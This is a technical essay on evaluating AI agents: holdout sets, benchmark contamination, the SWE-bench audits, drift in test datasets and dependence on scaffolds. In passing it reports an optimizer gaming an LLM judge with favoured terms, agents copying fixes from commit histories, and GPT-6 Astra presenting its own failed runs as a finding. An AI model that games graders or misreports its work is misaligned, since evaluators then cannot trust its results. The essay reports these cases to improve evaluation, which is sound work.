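Small holdouts also raise false alarms. Wahi's system warns of overfitting when the tuning score rises and the held-out score doesn't. An edit that fixes 12.5% of cases and breaks 7.5% is a real improvement of 5 points. On eight held-out cases, though, it would show no gain 54% of the time, so the warning would appear after more than half of such improvements.

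The same problem affects the tuning of judges. Wahi reports that an LLM judge tuned on 15 code directories matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Overfitting probably explains at least part of the drop. However, people scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model scored the other 39, so differences in labeling may also explain some of it.

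Wahi's most successful change was to make the judge write its reasoning before its score. This raised exact agreement to 51.9%, the best of six rounds, from 42.6% in the worst. Compared with the first round, the gain was 5.6 points, or 3 directories out of 54. The judge's average error also shrank, so the change may well help, but the 9.3-point gain is partly due to using the worst round as the baseline.

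A held-out set also can't reveal that tuning has exploited the judge's preferences. In another of Wahi's tests, the optimizer filled the agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, although the agent found defects no more precisely than before. New cases graded by the same judge would have shown the same false improvement, so staff need to label some of the held-out runs themselves.

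### Splitting, freezing and retiring cases

Suppose the shop has 400 labelled requests. It could tune on 250 and hold out 150, as follows:

1. Group related requests, such as those from one customer or one template, and keep each group on the same side of the split. Otherwise the held-out set will contain near-copies of the tuning cases.
2. Split the groups at random within each type of request, before any tuning. Wahi also balances the two sides by whether the untuned agent passed.
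3. Freeze the held-out cases, their gold annotations and the grader. Record a checksum, and store the cases where neither the agent nor anyone tuning it can open them.
4. Tune on the 250 cases, reading as many failures as necessary, and choose a single candidate.
5. Write down how large an improvement the release requires. Then run the old and new versions on all 150 held-out cases and report only the two pass rates.
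6. Log every comparison. Retire the held-out set after a number of comparisons fixed in advance, or move a single case out as soon as someone reads it to fix the agent. Retired cases join the tuning set, and newly labelled requests replace them.

Some benchmarks for automated tuning already work this way. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) scores only the final version of a scaffold on held-out tasks. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to make a language model run faster. The benchmark uses one random seed to choose the practice requests and another to choose those for the final score. Fresh cases are easy to produce when software can generate realistic ones.

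Raising the improvement required in step 5 rejects more candidates that are no better, but also more that are. If 20% of the 150 cases change their verdict between versions, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of about 3.7 points. With a required margin of one standard error, a candidate that is no better will pass about 16% of the time. If ten such candidates have independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 83%. Doubling the margin lowers that chance to 21%, but then a candidate that is truly 5 points better passes only about a quarter of the time.

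The shop would need about 155 held-out cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, again assuming the verdict changes on a fifth of them. It would need about 625 to detect a 5-point gain. A shop with 150 held-out cases can reasonably release small improvements based on the tuning cases and use the held-out set mainly to catch serious harm.

If a held-out run shows the agent refunding the wrong customer, someone has to read that run, because fixing the fault matters more than keeping the case secret. Step 6 allows for this.

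Splitting only 30 cases into tuning and holdout sets makes little sense. Wahi's system skips the holdout below 20 cases and relies on other checks, including a limit of one new example per edit and a search for passages copied from the tuning cases. A reviewing model also checks whether each new rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced. "Refuse refunds after 30 days" would pass because it is the shop's policy, but "Refuse refunds for kettles over $45" would fail if the optimizer had inferred it from three bad runs. The shop could use all 30 cases for tuning and estimate the pass rate from new requests that staff label after the prompt is final.

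## Test cases that models have seen or that do not resemble real use

Holding out 150 of the shop's 400 requests protects the score on them from tuning, but they still come from the same collection as the other 250. If the model saw that collection in training, it will score too high on both parts. If customers often make a kind of request that the collection lacks, the shop won't learn how the agent handles it. And if the shop runs every test in one scaffold, it won't learn how the model would do in another.

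### How answers reach the model

Contamination means that test cases or their answers reached the model before or during the test. This happens mainly through training data. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public Python projects, and developers train models on the code and discussions of the same projects. A model may have been trained on the bug report, the fix and the release notes even if nobody intended to teach it the test. People also repost benchmark tasks and solutions, which gives a model more chances to learn them.

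An agent can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, guards against this in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, the group blocks network access and deletes all version history from after the original bug report. These measures don't affect what the model learned in training.

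The effect on a score depends on how many cases the model has seen and how much that helps. Let c be the share of cases it has seen, p its pass rate on cases like these without having seen them, and q its pass rate on the ones it has. The score is then too high by

c(q − p)

Suppose a model has seen 20% of the test cases and passes 95% of those, but would have passed only 60% of them had it not seen them. Its overall score is then 7 points too high. A weaker model that has seen the same cases and also passes 95% of them, but would otherwise have passed 30%, gains 13 points. Contamination can therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one than it is.

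### Tests for contamination

The most direct way to check whether models have seen the test cases is to write new ones that are equally hard and compare scores. Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. Its GSM1k has about 1,200 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K text tended to have larger drops. The leading models of the time dropped very little.

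Altering old cases takes less work than writing new ones. Apple's GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated new versions with other names and numbers. Scores generally fell when only the numbers changed, though not by much for the strongest models. A drop can mean that a model had memorised the original, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. In GSM-Symbolic's best-known result, scores dropped by up to 65% when each question included an irrelevant remark, which reflects distraction more than memory.

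The most informative change to an agent's test case is one that should change the outcome. For example, the shop could move the kettle's purchase date back by 40 days and leave everything else the same. An agent that checks eligibility will then refuse the refund, while one that has memorized "order 1182, refund $40" will still issue it.

Evaluators can also compare a model's performance on cases that closely resemble its training data with its performance on cases that don't. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two coding benchmarks between the problems most and least similar to the training data. Problems that are common online may also be simpler, so memorization probably accounts for only part of such a gap.

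Tasks that are newer than the model's training data avoid much of this uncertainty. LiveCodeBench, another benchmark Ganhotra discusses, collects programming problems by date, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. The method also works for agents. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. The game is nearly ten years old and models have learned a lot about it in training, so the researchers also used its sequel, released in 2026.

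| Player | Original, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% of runs won | 35% |
| Top human players (estimate) | 85% | 95% |

Astra did better on the sequel, which it knew less about. This doesn't show that prior knowledge was useless, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. Human players' odds of winning rose by a factor of 3.4, compared with 2.6 for Astra. The difference is consistent with a modest benefit from knowing the original, but not with Astra mostly repeating what it had read.

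All of these tests need many cases to detect a moderate effect. An evaluator would need about 740 old cases and 740 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the 7-point inflation in the earlier example. Once someone publishes the new cases, later models may have seen them too.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of 500 tasks, in August 2024. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the tasks.

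OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a specific implementation that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never gives that name, so the tests crash if a working fix calls the function something else. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a code change that had fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one of them while the tests covered all three.

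The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated before it labelled the benchmark "Flawed". This does not necessarily contradict METR's review, in which maintainers found that the tests rarely rejected a valid patch, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted correct solutions that the tests did reject. An overly strict test does not change the result if the agent's patch is wrong anyway or happens to use the expected name.

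Faulty tests also make memory more useful, because a model can remember a function name that nobody could work out from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

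That knowledge may have come from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark. It would be an advantage in ordinary work, but it is a problem here because the task is supposed to measure whether the agent can fix a bug, and passing depended on knowing a name the original developers had chosen.

OpenAI then looked for direct signs of memorisation in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details from the model under test. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't supplied the details itself. All three models reproduced fixes or descriptions for some tasks.

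The published examples of memorization aren't equally convincing. GPT-5.2 produced the right fix after a hint that a function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", but the fix is two lines long, and a good programmer could guess most of it from the hint. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number and quoted the task's description and the corrected pattern for valid usernames, which is very hard to explain unless it had memorized them.

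OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but it doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score. Recalling a fix under questioning also doesn't prove that a model used it when solving the task, and a model that recalls nothing may still have learned something useful from the same pages.

### The replacement

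OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same probe had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. It withdrew that advice in July 2026. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

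Some faults raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers identified weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The other faulty tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, had tests that were too strict or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. If agents had failed all of those, no score could have exceeded about 75%. The best score was 80.3%, so agents must have passed some of them. They may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered them, or found the solution in the environment, which Luo and colleagues often saw agents do on this benchmark.

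Both audits started from tasks that looked suspicious or that a model had failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good work, but it is likely to miss tests that accept bad work, because an undeserved pass doesn't draw attention to the task.

Ganhotra argues that developers should publish an audit trail with every leaderboard score, including what reviewers found, any unstated requirements in the tests, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI published its overall findings on SWE-Bench Pro but not its label for each task, so outsiders can't calculate that second score. Some developers give a partial warning. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it noted evidence of memorisation next to the SWE-Bench Pro result, and when Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it acknowledged that its screens had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra points out that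 both companies kept reporting the scores. He wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks, which are much harder for models to memorise but impossible for outsiders to check.

### Cases that don't match the traffic

A private golden dataset can be free of contamination and still predict badly, because its mix of cases differs from what customers ask for. Let g be the share of a request type in the golden dataset, l its share in live traffic, and p the agent's pass rate on it. The golden score exceeds the live pass rate by

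Σ (g − l)p

summed over all types. Suppose the shop wrote its dataset when it sold only kitchenware online, and has since opened to exchanges and gifts:

| Request | Agent's pass rate | Share of golden dataset | Share of live requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary refund | 95% | 70% | 45% |
| Late return | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Exchange | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| Gift without an order number | 40% | 0% | 15% |

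The golden score is 84%, but the agent handles only 70% of live requests correctly. This gap can open without any change in the agent. Reweighting the golden dataset's three request types by their shares of live traffic gives 76%, which removes more than half of the error. The rest remains because the dataset has no gift returns. From the golden dataset, the shop can conclude only that the live pass rate is between 64%, if the agent fails every gift return, and 79%, if it passes them all.

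Such gaps come from how people write test cases as well as from the cases' age. Writers prefer requests with one clear answer because those are easy to grade. Yao and colleagues reworded τ-bench's instructions until each allowed a single final state. This made the grading fairer, but real customers don't reword their requests to remove ambiguity. A dataset can also be too easy because someone copied its cases from the examples in the agent's manual.

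Datasets built from past failures have a different bias. At first they are harder than live traffic, since the agent got every case wrong. Once the team fixes those failures, the dataset becomes easier than live traffic, at least for this agent. These datasets also contain only the failures that somebody noticed. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will complain, but one who gets a refund that the policy forbids probably won't. An agent that approved every refund would therefore score well on a dataset built from complaints.

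Model-written answers add errors. Suppose a language model drafts the approved answers for 100 cases and gets 8 wrong. The shop's agent, built on the same model, makes the same mistake on 6 of those 8, answers the other 2 correctly, and passes 80 of the remaining 92 cases. A new agent also passes 80 of the 92 and gets all 8 right. Scored against the approved answers, the shop's agent passes 86 cases and the new agent passes 80, even though the new agent answers 88 correctly and the shop's agent only 82.

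| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score against the drafted answers | 86% | 80% |
| Truly correct | 82% | 88% |

The improvement looks like a six-point regression. Teams usually check a gold annotation only when the agent fails on it, and with the old agent that would expose just 2 of the 8 wrong annotations. Staff need to check some of the passes too.

The best protection against drift is for staff to regularly take a random sample of live requests, label them, and sort them by type. If a type that makes up 5% of traffic is missing from the golden dataset, a sample of 100 requests has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one example. A sample of that size is enough to notice the gap, but too small to measure the agent's pass rate on that type.

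### A test on real office work

Public benchmarks have the same coverage problem on a larger scale, because they favour tasks that a program can grade. To test what this leaves out, Epoch AI gave models work that its own staff do. In the first round, which Mantell and Stewart describe, six models did 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace, and one attempt per task. The score was the percentage of points the result earned on a rubric for human work, so 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

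*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of the November round. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, would not have predicted this gap, because the two models roughly tie on it.

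The earlier round suggests that the gap between the two companies' models may not be fixed. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and their index scores were 166 and 169. Fable 5.2 then reached 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the two rounds are comparable, both companies' newer models scored higher on the index, but only Anthropic's did better on Epoch's own work.

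With so few tasks, though, the gap is uncertain. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval around an average difference of 17 points would run from roughly 0 to 34. Epoch's tasks also reflect one organisation's taste in charts and research, so another employer might rank the models differently.

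*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that gave Astra a finished experiment to analyse would not have tested for this. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding, which are also the tasks that benchmarks cover best.

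An average of 65% also doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues note that every one of those results would have gone back for revision if a person had handed it in. The task set changes as models improve. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for measuring progress, but the average then describes the work that models still can't do. A twelfth task with a score of 100% would raise the average from 65% to 68%.

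### A model that knows only one scaffold

A model can also learn habits that suit one scaffold. Developers of open coding models often collect training runs in OpenHands, a popular open scaffold, and then report scores in OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified to test four fine-tuned coding models and the two models they were built from in three other scaffolds. Two of these scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full coding tools with a planning stage. The third, mini-swe-agent, is about 100 lines long and only lets the model type commands. Two of the fine-tuned models were trained on OpenHands runs, and the other two came from different training pipelines.

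| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, not fine-tuned | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model, trained on OpenHands runs, fell from 49.7% to 20.4% on the same 500 tasks. The first figure is a published score and the second comes from Thangarajah and colleagues' own run, so differences in set-up may account for a little of the drop. But the model scored 46.0% in their own run in Claude Code, which is still more than 25 points above 20.4%.

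Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because scores vary by fewer points among the models that weren't fine-tuned. This is less clear in proportional terms. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, a larger share than any of the three models built from it. Mini-swe-agent seems hard for small models in general.

A fairer measure is how much of the benefit of fine-tuning carries over. The Nebius model beats the model it was built from by 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. So about three quarters of the benefit disappeared in the least familiar scaffold, but fine-tuning still helped. It did harm only for SWE-Lego in OpenCode. SWE-Lego writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't read, so most runs contained no usable action. Its score of 8.4% is therefore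 not evidence that the model can't fix bugs.

The paper attributes the other drops mainly to differences in each scaffold's planning conventions. Asking the Nebius model to write a plan first raised its score by only 2.4 points in Claude Code and 2.2 in OpenCode. Plans from a stronger model helped more, but a better plan should help in any scaffold, so this doesn't show that planning caused the drops. Even with training on varied formats, Nex-N1 lost about half its score in OpenCode, though it kept its full score in Claude Code.

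These are small open models, and the results may not apply to much larger ones with broader training. But scaffolds matter for other models too. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and it reran key models because the old and new results were not comparable. A buyer should look for results in the scaffold they plan to use. Some developers now test performance across agent scaffolds, and the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has a section on it.

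### Reading the pattern of drops

Contamination, narrow coverage and a poor fit with a scaffold can all make an agent perform worse than expected after release, but a tester can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. The table assumes the score on the original cases was high.

| Cause | Same cases, different scaffold | New cases of the same types | Random live requests |
|---|---|---|---|
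| Model has seen the cases | Mostly holds | Falls | Falls |
| Team has tuned to the cases | Mostly holds | Falls | Falls |
| Narrow coverage | Holds | Holds | Falls |
| Fit to one scaffold | Falls | Holds | Falls if the live scaffold differs |

Exposure in training and repeated tuning can produce the same gap between scores on old and new cases. To tell them apart, the shop can run both sets with the prompt it used before any tuning. If the gap disappears, tuning was the cause. If it remains, the model probably knew the old cases, or the new ones are harder.

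To check whether the new cases are harder, an evaluator can test a model that finished training before the old cases became public. Suppose a recent model scores 80% on the old cases and 68% on the new ones, while the older model scores 55% and 50%. The older model can't have seen either set, so its 5-point drop is a rough estimate of the extra difficulty, and the other 7 points of the recent model's 12-point drop are more likely to come from exposure. Human testers can also provide this comparison, as they did for Slay the Spire. The estimate is rough because harder cases don't lower every model's score by the same amount.

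Suppose the shop's agent scores 90% on the golden dataset, 89% on the same cases in the live scaffold, 84% on newly written cases of the same types, and 72% on random live requests. The scaffold is not the problem. The score falls 6 points from old cases to new ones and another 12 from new cases to live requests, so the shop should first find out which live requests its dataset lacks. The 6-point drop may be chance. With 100 cases in each set, it has a standard error of 4.7 points, and the shop would need about 490 cases in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that size.
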